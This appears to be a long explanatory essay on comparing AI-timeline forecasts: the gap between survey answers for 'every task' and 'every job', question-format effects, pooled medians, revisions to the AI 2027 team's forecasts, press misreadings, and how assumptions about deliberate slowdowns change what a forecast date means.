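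Most forecasters publish only a few percentiles, from which we can infer even less about the gap. In the winter of 2025–26, Lifland gave AC a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027 and TED-AI a 50% chance of arriving by the start of 2035. Together, these imply at least a 40% chance that AC would arrive after mid-2027 and TED-AI would follow by the start of 2035, less than seven and a half years later. Lifland also gave superintelligence a 60% chance of following AC within three years. Superintelligence requires TED-AI, so this implies at least a 60% chance of TED-AI arriving within three years of AC, a much stronger conclusion than the two dates support.

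## What do surveys show when similar milestones are asked about separately?

In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group, asked some AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task, and asked others when machines would be able to do every job. The median answer was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for jobs. The group asked the same questions in 2016 and 2022, and both times the date for jobs was more than 70 years later than the date for tasks.

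The first milestone is *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The second is the *full automation of labour* (FAOL), which arrives when people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In both questions, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues told respondents to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption" (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025).

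HLMI and FAOL ought to arrive at about the same time. A former AI Impacts employee wrote in a LessWrong post, *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, that Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, meant "task" very broadly, so that a whole occupation counts as one complicated task. Machines that can do every task can therefore do every job, so by the ordering rule for nested milestones, a coherent forecaster's FAOL date is no later than their HLMI date. It could be a little earlier because some tasks aren't part of anyone's job. But the researchers' median date for FAOL was later than their median date for HLMI.

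### Three surveys of AI researchers

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the first survey, answered in 2016 by 352 researchers who had published at one of two leading machine learning conferences. Their combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45. A smaller group answered the question about full automation of labor (FAOL) and gave it a 10% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 122.

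AI Impacts repeated the survey with 738 researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. The 2023 survey received 1,714 usable answers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 774 about full automation of labor (FAOL).

| Survey | HLMI, 10% | FAOL, 10% | Years between | HLMI, 50% | FAOL, 50% | Years between |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2025 | 2036 | 11 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
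| 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 21 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2037 | 10 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

The dates for HLMI and FAOL are much closer together at 10% probability than at 50%. In the 2023 survey, they were 69 years apart at 50% but only 10 years apart at 10%, where researchers gave 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL. Adding the 69-year gap to the 10% date for HLMI would wrongly put the 10% date for FAOL at 2096.

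Surveyed researchers put FAOL about two to four times as far away as HLMI, and within each survey the ratio was similar for the 10% date and the median. In 2023 the 10% date was 4 years away for HLMI and 14 for FAOL, a ratio of 3.5, while the medians were 24 and 93 years away, a ratio of 3.9. The corresponding ratios were 4 and 3.7 in 2022, and 2.2 and 2.7 in 2016. Asking about jobs instead of tasks seems to multiply the whole forecast by a similar factor, which adds fewer years to a short wait than to a long one. The smaller gap in years at the 10% date therefore doesn't show that researchers' answers are more coherent about the near future.

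The same arithmetic explains much of the change between 2022 and 2023, when the HLMI median moved 13 years earlier and the FAOL median moved 48 years earlier. The wait for HLMI fell from 38 years to 24 and the wait for FAOL fell from 142 years to 93, so both became a little over a third shorter. The larger shift in the FAOL median therefore doesn't necessarily mean that researchers changed their minds far more about jobs. AI Impacts also invited authors from four more venues in 2023, but this probably explains little of the change, because authors from the original two conferences and the other respondents gave HLMI medians less than a year apart and FAOL medians about six years apart.

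The FAOL median is also more sensitive to small changes in the probabilities, because the FAOL forecast rises more slowly. Between 10% and 50%, the 2023 forecast for HLMI rises by an average of two percentage points a year, and the one for FAOL by about half a point. At those rates, adding five points to every probability would make the HLMI median two and a half years earlier and the FAOL median about ten years earlier.

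The gap between forecasts for tasks and forecasts for jobs appears in more than one group of researchers. In 2016, researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia gave a median of 30 years for HLMI and 104 for FAOL. For those who had been undergraduates in North America, the medians were 74 and 169 years. The two groups disagreed greatly about when AI would reach each milestone, but both put FAOL more than 70 years after HLMI.

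### Asking for a year or a probability

The surveys also used two question formats. Half of the respondents got the *fixed-probabilities* format and estimated how many years it would take for the chance of a milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half got the *fixed-years* format and estimated the chance that AI would reach the milestone within, for example, 10, 20 and 50 years. Each person had the same format throughout.

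In both the fixed-probability and fixed-year formats, respondents give three points on the same arrival distribution, so the two formats should lead to the same forecast. But in 2023 the median forecast for HLMI was 2040 among the half of the sample given fixed probabilities and 2057 among the half given fixed years. The published median of 2047 combines the two groups' answers.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar effect from a 2019 survey. Timelines were 57% shorter when respondents gave years for fixed probabilities than when they gave probabilities for fixed years. Nobody knows which format gives more accurate forecasts, so AI Impacts gives them equal weight.

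This effect can't explain why FAOL comes so much later than HLMI. In its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts gave each format to half of the people who answered each question, so any bias from the format affects both milestones. The fixed-years format did differ slightly, with a last date 40 years away for HLMI and 50 for the other milestones, because AI Impacts kept a mistake from an earlier survey for consistency. The wording also had a larger effect than the format, since asking about jobs instead of tasks nearly quadrupled the median wait for HLMI, while changing the format doubled it.

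Two surveys' forecasts for HLMI could differ by 17 years just because one survey used fixed probabilities in its question and the other used fixed years.

### Why would jobs take so much longer than tasks?

Researchers may think of a "task" as something small and well defined. A job also includes vague responsibilities, such as noticing that a project is going wrong or deciding what to do next. If so, machines could do every task on a list and still be unable to do the whole job.

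The 2023 answers about AI research fit this explanation. In the preprint of their paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported a median of 19 years for AI to carry out a machine learning study and write a good paper about it. The job of AI researcher had a later median than any of the survey's 39 individual tasks, the latest of which had a median of 27 years. The job's median was therefore also later than the 24 years for HLMI. Taken literally, the pooled answers imply that machines will do every task better than people before they can do the job of AI researcher.

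The examples that people saw first may have strengthened this impression. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Before the HLMI question, respondents instead considered up to four of the survey's 39 tasks. The 39 tasks were mostly easier than the jobs, and respondents thought all but six would probably be feasible within ten years. Someone who has just thought about folding laundry and writing a history essay may imagine that "every task" means tasks like those.

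The LessWrong post's author favours an explanation along these lines and suggests a test. AI Impacts chose each person's sample tasks at random, so if the examples affect forecasts, people who got easy ones should have given earlier dates for HLMI.

Some respondents may have given late dates for FAOL because they assumed that tasks are purely mental but jobs include physical work. The survey gave them some reason to think so, since only four of the 39 tasks needed a robot body, and most respondents probably saw none of those four. But the jobs that respondents expected to last longest are evidence against this explanation. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences, with 77. If the difficulty of automating physical work were the main reason for the late dates, we would expect more answers naming manual jobs such as plumbing and fewer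 naming mathematical ones.

"Full automation of labour" may also sound as if machines have already replaced workers. Respondents might therefore have estimated when businesses would adopt the machines, despite the instruction to think about feasibility. Grace and colleagues raised this possibility in the preprint, based on their experience of testing the questions. AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) explains that test respondents talked aloud about what they thought each question meant.

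The survey's definition of FAOL requires only capability, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, states that the estimate "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". Language models drafted most of the report and people checked it, so it is unclear whether the error began with a model or a person. Adoption could explain the whole difference only if researchers expected employers to keep paying people for nearly 70 years after machines could do the same work better and for less money. A few researchers might believe that about some professions, but it would be a strange view of the whole economy.

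Another difference is that only the HLMI question told people to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The HLMI date is therefore a conditional forecast, and the FAOL date might be later because it allows for wars and other disasters. If the probability of HLMI rises evenly between the published dates, it is about 30% by 2037, when FAOL is at 10%. For disruption to explain the difference, it would have to prevent two-thirds of the cases in which the milestone would otherwise be reached by 2037. Very few people expect that much disruption in the next decade or so. As the LessWrong post points out, even COVID didn't set AI back by decades.

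Many respondents had also given the subject little thought. In 2023 only 7.6% said they had thought "a great deal" about when something like HLMI would arrive, and the large effect of the question's format suggests that many were making up an answer on the spot. People without a settled view are presumably more easily influenced by examples and by the sound of a phrase. But careless answers can't be the whole explanation, because they alone should sometimes put HLMI later than FAOL, and in all three surveys FAOL was later by more than 60 years.

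The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues is further evidence that respondents don't pay much attention to definitions. Its main question used an easier milestone, at which machines can do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The median forecast was 2060, no earlier than the 2058 that Zhang and colleagues got when they used the same method to reanalyse the 2016 answers about *every* task. If researchers had become more pessimistic between the surveys, that could have offset some of the effect of the easier milestone. The answers of 49 people from the 2016 survey who were asked the original question again in 2019 hint at this. Their median moved from 2062 to 2076, but the change wasn't statistically significant.

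Forecast dates hardly changed with a real difference in difficulty, but they shifted by most of a century with a change in wording that was not supposed to matter. The most likely explanation is that people respond to a general impression of the milestone, which depends on words like "task" and "labour" and on the examples they have just read. Adoption and physical work may explain some of the remaining difference.

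AI Impacts tried a third approach that avoided both words, asking researchers how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. If progress continued at the same pace, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, which is much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. This somewhat supports the earlier date. But an area such as speech recognition is much more like a task than a job, so people who think tasks are easier to automate than jobs would give the same answer.

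### Pooled medians and individual beliefs

The 69-year gap between HLMI and FAOL is the difference between the medians of two pooled forecasts. AI Impacts asked some respondents about HLMI and others about FAOL, so no respondent gave dates for both.

To make a pooled forecast, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, which gave a probability for every date. They then averaged everyone's probabilities at each date. The pooled median is the date at which this average reaches 50%.

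The gap between two pooled medians can be very different from the gap a typical respondent expects. The table illustrates this with five invented researchers, each certain about both dates, and shows two versions of their beliefs about FAOL.

| Researcher | HLMI | FAOL, version 1 | Gap | FAOL, version 2 | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2030 | 2032 | 2 | 2110 | 80 |
| 2 | 2035 | 2110 | 75 | 2117 | 82 |
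| 3 | 2045 | 2120 | 75 | 2120 | 75 |
| 4 | 2115 | 2117 | 2 | 2152 | 37 |
| 5 | 2150 | 2152 | 2 | 2032 | −118 |

In both versions the pooled medians are 2045 and 2117, 72 years apart. But in version 1 most researchers expect a gap of only two years, while in version 2 the median gap is 75 years. Researcher 5 in version 2 thinks machines will be able to do every job by 2032 but not every task until 2150. That opinion is odd, but it is more coherent under the designers' definitions than any of the others.

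The two versions differ only in how they pair the same five FAOL dates with the HLMI dates. A survey that asks different people about each milestone can't show how the dates are paired, however many people answer.

The average gap is 31 years in both versions, since averages can be subtracted even when medians can't. This doesn't help with the real data, because some people answered "never", which AI Impacts recorded as 100 million years. The choice of number didn't affect the pooled medians, but a few such answers would push the average date far beyond any sensible forecast.

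The 69-year gap measures the effect of asking one question instead of the other. Respondents were randomly assigned to the questions, so the two groups should have had similar beliefs, and the difference between their medians must come from the questions and whatever preceded them. To learn how long a typical researcher expects to wait between the milestones, AI Impacts would have to ask the same people about both, as the LessWrong post suggests. Many of them might then notice that the milestones are nearly the same and give nearly the same date for both.

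The FAOL median is also less reliable than the HLMI median. It is 93 years away, but people with the fixed-years format gave no probabilities beyond 50 years, so their later probabilities come entirely from the fitted curve. That curve always rises to 100%, so someone who gave FAOL a 20% chance within 50 years is counted as certain that it will happen eventually, even if they think it probably won't. The post treats 2116, the median year, as roughly "maybe never".

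The post cites an analysis by Tom Adamczewski that merged the answers to both questions into one forecast, with a median of 2073. This may be a fair summary of what researchers say about human-level AI across the two ways of asking. But 2073 isn't a forecast for either HLMI or FAOL alone, and a different mixture of the two questions would give a different year.

### More recent forecasts

AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024 and said in an October 2025 FAQ that the results would be out soon. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large one, so people continued to quote 2047 as the expert view more than two years after the researchers were surveyed.

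Forecasters' recent record doesn't show who is right about when HLMI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared people who expected HLMI by 2030 with people who expected it later, and found that the two groups had predicted 2025's progress about equally well.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and other experts, as well as members of the public. One question asked about three scenarios for AI in 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress. The institute reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance.

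*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that the experts had actually predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened. If every expert were certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", the average answer would be 23%, even though every expert would be certain that most of the panel wouldn't choose it. The institute accepted the criticism and changed the wording in its report and in its online post, *Introducing LEAP*. The 23% is therefore a forecast of future opinion, so it can't be placed on an arrival distribution for HLMI or any other milestone.

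Metaculus questions have much more exact criteria, though they describe different milestones from HLMI and FAOL. Grace and colleagues noted that the median forecast for its harder question on general AI was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in early 2025. By October 2025 the median had moved later, to 2033. All of these forecasts predate METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed, so they are a poor guide to what the same forecasters would say in December 2026.

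In October 2025, the Metaculus medians for "weakly general" and general AI were just over six years apart. Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, so this gap is between the pooled forecasts of two overlapping groups. Someone who answered both questions might expect the milestones to be one year apart or twenty.

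## Has a forecaster changed their mind, or changed the question?

When the team behind *AI 2027* published their scenario in April 2025, they thought coding was most likely to be automated in 2027. In January 2026, TechCentral.ie reported that they had moved that date to the early 2030s. In November 2026 they forecast 2027 again, but for AI that can do all of AI research. The forecasters did change their minds in both directions, but these dates don't reliably show how far, because the milestone, the statistic and sometimes the forecaster also changed.

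The table lists the main forecasts. Lifland and Jurkovic published most of those from April 2025, and the AI Futures Project published the rest. An "overall" median is the forecaster's own judgement, which may differ from the model's output.

| Published | Forecaster | Milestone | Statistic | Date | Assumption about slowdowns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | Models, Lifland's settings | Superhuman coder | Model median | 2027 or 2028 | No slowdown |
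| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman coder | Overall median | 2028 | Not stated |
| April 2025 | Lifland | Superhuman coder | Overall median | 2030 | No slowdown |
| December 2025 | Model, Lifland's settings | AC | Model median | Late 2030 | Unclear |
| December 2025 | Lifland | AC | Overall median | Mid-2032 | Unclear |
| January 2026 | Kokotajlo | AC | Overall median | Late 2029 | Unclear |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | AC | Overall median | Mid-2028 | Unclear |
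| April 2026 | Lifland | AC | Overall median | Mid-2030 | Unclear |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | AC | Overall median | November 2027 | As fast as technically feasible |
| August 2026 | Halstead | AC | Overall median | January 2029 | As fast as technically feasible |
| August 2026 | Lifland | AC | Overall median | January 2030 | As fast as technically feasible |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | SAR | Median | End of 2028 | As fast as technically feasible |
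| November 2026 | All authors | SAR | "Likely" | During 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| November 2026 | All authors | TED-AI | 35–65% probability | Before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |

### Evidence, model or milestone?

Lifland's median for coding automation moved from 2030 to mid-2032 during 2025, but the two dates are for different milestones. The first is for the superhuman coder and the second is for the Automated Coder (AC), which doesn't have to be as fast or cheap. Any superhuman coder would also count as an AC, so Lifland's December median for the superhuman coder can't have been earlier than mid-2032. That median had therefore moved later by at least about two years, and the switch to an easier milestone hid any further movement. With Lifland's settings, the new model put the superhuman coder in December 2031 and AC in late 2030, so the further movement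 may have been about a year. This estimate is rough because the December 2031 date comes from a single run of the model, while the late 2030 date is the median of many runs.

The model changed much more than Lifland did. The AI Futures Project ran its old and new models on the same milestone, the superhuman coder, and the date moved by five years, from January 2027 to December 2031. It explained the difference roughly as follows:

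- **Two years** came from giving AI less credit for speeding up research before it can do all the coding. The old model had ignored the fact that software improvements get harder to find.
- **One year** came from expecting slower growth in compute and staff.
- **One year** came from including the compute that experiments need.
- **One year** came from new estimates of other settings. About 0.6 years of this was because AIs' coding time horizons had grown more slowly than the old settings implied.

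Only the 0.6 years clearly came from watching AI progress. Most of the rest came from thinking harder about how to model it.

Some of the change also came from fixing a mistake. The old model estimated how much AI would speed up research at each point between 2025 and the superhuman coder. Lifland and Jurkovic meant to interpolate only the part of the speed-up above 1. If the speed-up starts at 1.1 and ends at 8.5, for example, that part grows from 0.1 to 7.5. If it grows at a constant ratio, it reaches √(0.1 × 7.5), or about 0.87, at the halfway point, so the speed-up there is 1.87. Their code interpolated the full speed-up instead, which gave √(1.1 × 8.5), or about 3.06. This error made the model's median date for the superhuman coder about nine months too early.

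In April 2025, Lifland suspected that the models were missing something and chose an overall median two or three years later than their output. When the model's forecast changed by five years, his own didn't have to change as much. Kokotajlo was more willing to follow the model. In December, its forecast conflicted with his intuition that AC was less than five years away, but he kept its median and widened the range on both sides, leaving a 6% chance of no AGI even by 2050.

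Kokotajlo's next revision, from late 2029 to mid-2028, was based more on evidence. According to the AI Futures Project, newly tested models such as Claude Opus 4.6 had continued the fast growth in time horizons. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Opus 4.6 also impressed him enough that he lowered the time horizon he thought an AC would need from three years to one.

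Lowering that requirement did not change the milestone, because the time horizon is only Kokotajlo's estimate of how capable AIs must be to reach it. Cutting the horizon from three years to one removes about 1.6 doublings, which take a little over six months at four months each. If the doubling time stays constant, this one judgement accounts for about a third of the 18-month revision.

By August, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, and Lifland and colleagues were giving most weight to the coding speed-up. Kokotajlo estimated this speed-up as a factor of 2 at the time and 20 at AC, and he thought the part above 1 doubled every five months. That part needs about 4.2 doublings to grow from 1 to 19, which would take 21 months and gives May 2028. The full model, which allows progress to accelerate, gave an earlier date, and Kokotajlo brought it forward by another month. Lifland and colleagues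 had also changed what their forecasts assumed about slowdowns, so his revision since April combines a new method, new data and possibly a new question.

In November the headline milestone became the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). Kokotajlo had already forecast it in August, with a median at the end of 2028, so we can compare the two forecasts directly. If he thought in November that a SAR would probably arrive during 2027, his median had moved at least a year earlier in less than three months. Lifland and colleagues named METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration as the biggest reason.

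Mowshowitz thinks many forecasters who revised their dates in November should have done so earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for some time. If he is right, some of the revision came from forecasters believing a claim they had previously discounted, rather than from AI speeding up since August.

### What does a SAR date in 2027 imply about other milestones?

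By the rule for nested milestones, the November forecast of a SAR in 2027 means that Kokotajlo's median for AC must have moved from mid-2028 in April to the end of 2027 or earlier, however long he thinks the gap will be. This conclusion needs four premises:

- A SAR must also be an AC, as the December definition requires.
- "Likely" means a probability above 50%.
- Kokotajlo's November beliefs about AC and SAR make the same assumptions about slowdowns.
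- His April forecast made those assumptions too. If it allowed for a deliberate slowdown, he could have reached an earlier date in November partly by leaving that possibility out.

In August, Halstead's median for AC was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030, so the November forecast implies that Halstead's moved at least a year earlier and Lifland's at least two. Kokotajlo, the person most closely associated with *AI 2027*, already had a median of November 2027. His didn't have to move, so we learn least about his coding forecast from the new SAR date.

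The same reasoning doesn't work from SAR to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), because an early SAR date puts no limit on how late TED-AI may be. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objected that METR had studied only the automation of AI research. Many people who expect TED-AI to take a long time think the main obstacle comes after AI research is automated, when AIs need data from other fields. They could accept all of METR's findings, move their SAR date several years earlier and leave their TED-AI date almost unchanged. The AI Futures Project's model treats TED-AI as one more product of AI research, so the same evidence makes both dates earlier in that model.

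Tadepalli calls the idea that data will be such an obstacle only "generally plausible". But a forecaster who moves a TED-AI forecast by two years because the SAR forecast moved by two years is also making a claim about the rest of the economy, and the objection is right that METR didn't investigate that.

The evidence led Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, to expect full automation of AI research much sooner, but to see only a moderately higher chance that progress would then keep accelerating. For progress to keep accelerating without more chips, better AIs must supply more research labour, the extra labour must lead to more useful research, and the research must produce better AIs.

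Davidson thought METR's report was strong evidence that better AIs supply more labour, but weaker evidence that extra labour would continue to help. Progress had roughly doubled in speed without stalling for lack of compute. That rules out the most pessimistic views about experiments, but a compute shortage could still slow research later. Some new methods may also work only in larger training runs, which extra labour can't replace.

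### The press reports of January 2026

After the AI Futures Project released its new model, the Guardian ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The Independent, the Daily Mirror and others published similar stories. The AI Futures Project replied that these articles contained substantial errors, some of them from comparing numbers that described different things.

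Reporters compared 2027, the team's mode, with a date from the new model or with Kokotajlo's new median. But his old median was already later than 2027. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* in April 2025 that Kokotajlo's median for an "intelligence explosion" had moved to 2028 while the team was working on the scenario. They kept it in 2027 because that was still his mode and because changing it would have been annoying. Alexander suggested reading it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

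Several articles also implied that Kokotajlo held the forecast produced by Lifland's settings, which the model's website originally loaded by default. TechCentral.ie's "early 2030s" fits Lifland's forecast, but Kokotajlo's median for AC was late 2029.

We can estimate how much each error added. Suppose the new date was late 2030, the model's median for AC with Lifland's settings.

| Step | Dates | Approximate change |
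| --- | --- | --- |
| From the team's mode to Kokotajlo's median | 2027 to 2028 | 1 year |
| Kokotajlo's actual revision | 2028 to late 2029 | 1.5 years |
| From Kokotajlo's median to the model with Lifland's settings | Late 2029 to late 2030 | 1 year |

Kokotajlo's own revision accounts for less than half of the apparent delay of three and a half years. That revision is measured from the superhuman coder to AC, an easier milestone, so it understates how far his forecast for any one milestone had moved. His median for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030, or about two and a half years if "2028" means mid-2028. The newspapers were right that he expected powerful AI later than before.

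The date on the website also came from a single run of the model with every setting at its median value, rather than from the median of many simulations. The two methods can give quite different dates, just as adding the medians of two waiting times can give a different result from the median of the total wait.

The project accepted some responsibility because it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently. It changed the website to open with Kokotajlo's settings, but noted that the original page had said whose settings it used.

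### One forecaster's dates since 2018

Alongside its correction, the AI Futures Project published a graph of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median AGI forecasts going back to 2018. Lifland compiled it carefully, but it still includes answers to several different questions.

Kokotajlo's two medians from 2020, 2050 early in the year and 2030 in November, are for different events. The 2050 is Lifland's estimate for high-level machine intelligence, based on Kokotajlo giving it a 40% chance by 2040. The 2030 is the date by which Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of passing a "point of no return". This might happen before AGI, because people could lose control of the future before AI matches them at everything. Some of the 20-year difference may therefore be due to the change of event, and some to Lifland's guess about Kokotajlo's probabilities after 2040. A later entry, from November 2023, gives 2027 as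 the median for AI that could automate 99% of fully remote jobs.

Lifland was stricter with a personal forecast from 2020, which gave 2041 for Metaculus' "weakly general" AI, a much easier milestone than AGI. Lifland's record doesn't convert that date and lists the AGI median for those years as unknown. The next entry, from 2021, is 2060 for transformative AI. If Lifland had used the 2041 date, the graph would have shown a 19-year delay that might never have happened.

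A forecaster can have several reasons for a revision. When Kokotajlo moved his AGI median from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, he credited an argument by Lifland and Jurkovic, but added that events had probably shaped the intuitions that made it convincing. Lifland moved from 2038 to 2035 in 2024, at least partly because he had spent a lot of time around people who expected AGI sooner. He may have been sensibly learning from what they knew, or it could have been social pressure, and a graph of medians doesn't show which.

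### What do the dates assume?

The April 2025 forecasts for the superhuman coder assumed that neither governments nor companies would slow AI down. They also excluded nuclear war, pandemics, solar flares and serious disruption to supply chains. The AI Futures Project's later forecasts were less clear on this point. Its supplementary notes implied that the dates allowed for non-technical slowdowns, but the forecasters hadn't thought much about this, and some had assumed the opposite. In August 2026 they agreed to forecast what would happen if AI progressed as fast as technically feasible.

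Greenblatt's spring forecasts, by contrast, mainly leave out aggressive attempts to stop AI. If an ordinary law required two months of testing before a company could use a new model, his dates should include the delay, while the project's August dates shouldn't. In November the project assumed only that there would be no *substantial* deliberate slowdown, which is closer to Greenblatt's assumption.

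A small chance of a slowdown makes little difference to a forecast, but a larger one can move it from likely to unlikely. Suppose a forecaster gives a SAR a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if nobody intervenes, and thinks there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that would prevent this. If the slowdown is equally likely whether AI progresses quickly or not, the overall chance of a SAR by then is 70% of 60%, or 42%. The forecaster can truthfully say that a SAR will probably arrive by the end of 2027 if there is no slowdown, and also that it probably won't arrive by then once the chance of a slowdown is included.

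In reality, governments and companies are more likely to intervene if AI is advancing alarmingly fast. Suppose the chance of a slowdown is 45% in the futures where a SAR would otherwise arrive by the end of 2027, and 7.5% in the other futures. The overall chance of a slowdown is still 30%, but the chance of a SAR by the end of 2027 falls to 33% (55% of 60%).

This also affects how we should score the forecast. Nobody intervenes in 70% of these futures, and a SAR arrives by the end of 2027 in only 47% of those (33 of the 70 percentage points). That is lower than the forecaster's 60% because the lack of a slowdown is a sign that progress was less alarming. The 60% is the chance that a SAR would arrive by then if nobody were going to intervene, while the 47% is the chance that one arrives given that nobody does. "As fast as technically feasible" sounds more like the 60%, but "assuming no slowdown"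 could mean either.

Lifland and colleagues want the assumption to turn out to be false. They used their November forecast to argue for a pause, or at least a much slower pace. If companies follow that advice and 2027 ends without a SAR, the forecast won't have been wrong, but nobody will be able to confirm it.

The date also depends on whether the forecast is for a company's first working system or its public release. The project forecasts when the leading company will have the AI internally. In their April 2025 forecast, Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that companies' internal models were about 1.2 months ahead of public ones, with an 80% range from a week to six months. That gap is small compared with the uncertainty in the forecasts, but it can move a milestone into the next calendar year. The delay could be much longer for a SAR, because a company might prefer to keep such a valuable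 AI researcher to itself.

### Is the world ahead of *AI 2027* or behind it?

*AI 2027* made enough dated predictions for people to check them as events unfolded. In autumn 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* found the world about one month behind the scenario. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress was at 65% of the scenario's pace, but this figure combines results that varied greatly across measures.

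| Measure | Prediction | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | A rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Coding time horizon | A rising curve | 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |

The time horizon has two results because the graph the team originally published contained an error. Progress was slightly ahead of a typical run of their April 2025 model but well behind the curve on the graph. The averaging method also mattered. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 58–66% by averaging over categories of prediction, but a mean of 75% and a median of 84% by averaging over individual predictions.

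The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that AI's speed-up of research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted, and that the 65% mainly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centre construction. Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed that the speed-up was behind. They said they had overestimated how much AI was helping when the scenario began, so the speed-up they estimated for the end of 2025 was about what they had originally assumed for its start.

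By August 2026, the overall pace was estimated at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's, and 75% was used to extrapolate. In the scenario, AI takes over coding around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, this would take 32 months and fall in December 2027. At 75%, it would take 28 months and fall in August 2027. This method assumes the pace stays the same. In February, when Lifland and Kokotajlo allowed for slower growth in compute and staff, their estimate moved from late 2027 to mid-2028.

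In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. Progressing at 75% of the scenario's pace for 19 months would leave the world almost five months behind it, so the two measures differ by nearly ten months.

They can both be right, because a company's AI can speed up its research before the speedup has much effect on benchmarks or revenue. Part of the contrast also comes from METR's access to Anthropic's internal evidence about the effect on research, for which the earlier gradings had to rely on surveys and outside estimates. The five-month lead depends on METR's central estimate and would be smaller, or might disappear, at the low end of METR's range.

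## How can forecasts be put on a common footing, and how much disagreement remains?

In the spring of 2026, a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog compared Daniel Kokotajlo's new median of mid-2028 with the views of six well-known figures in AI. The reader concluded that Kokotajlo was closest to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who expected an AI researcher by March 2028. But Kokotajlo's date was for the Automated Coder (AC). An AI that can do research by itself can almost certainly do the coding too, so anyone who expects one by March 2028 should also expect an AC by then. Altman therefore expected automated coding sooner than Kokotajlo did, by an unknown amount. March 2028 may not have been a forecast, however. According to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, OpenAI's chief scientist presented it as one of the company's "internal goals", and it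 is unclear how confident OpenAI was of meeting it.

Six steps would prevent most mistakes of this kind:

1. Write out both definitions in full, including whom the AI has to match, at what cost, and whether an AI that a company keeps secret counts.
2. Turn phrases like "within three years" into calendar dates, and use forecasts made at about the same time.
3. Check that both forecasts assume the same thing about deliberate slowdowns.
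4. Compare a median with a median, and also compare the probabilities for a single shared date.
5. Ask each forecaster about the other's milestone.
6. Ask each forecaster how long the gap between the two milestones will be if the first comes early, and again if it comes late.

Readers can do the first four alone if the forecasters have published enough. The last two need the forecasters' help.

Writing out a definition often exposes an undefined word. Another reader of the blog complained that the phrase "virtually all cognitive tasks", in the description of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), is useless unless "virtually" is defined. The reader compared it to predicting when spaceships will reach "almost" the speed of light, where 99% is much harder to reach than 98%. The AI Futures Project's exact test partly answers this by specifying 95% of remote jobs.

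A third reader objected that no company will face the choice that defines an AC. Losing all the engineers might be catastrophic at first, later a big setback, and eventually no loss at all. It's unclear where on this scale the milestone lies. A fourth suggested using the moment when a company's spending on AI reaches a certain fraction of its payroll. An accountant could check that, but a company might spend as much on AI as on its engineers and still need both. The project admitted its definition had weaknesses but replied that the alternatives it had considered all seemed worse.

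The second step matters because "two to three years" refers to different dates depending on when it is said. Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon'*, reports that in October 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years. The article also reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave two to three years for AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks. Amodei was speaking in January 2025, so his dates were early 2027 to early 2028, while Hassabis's were late 2028 to late 2029.

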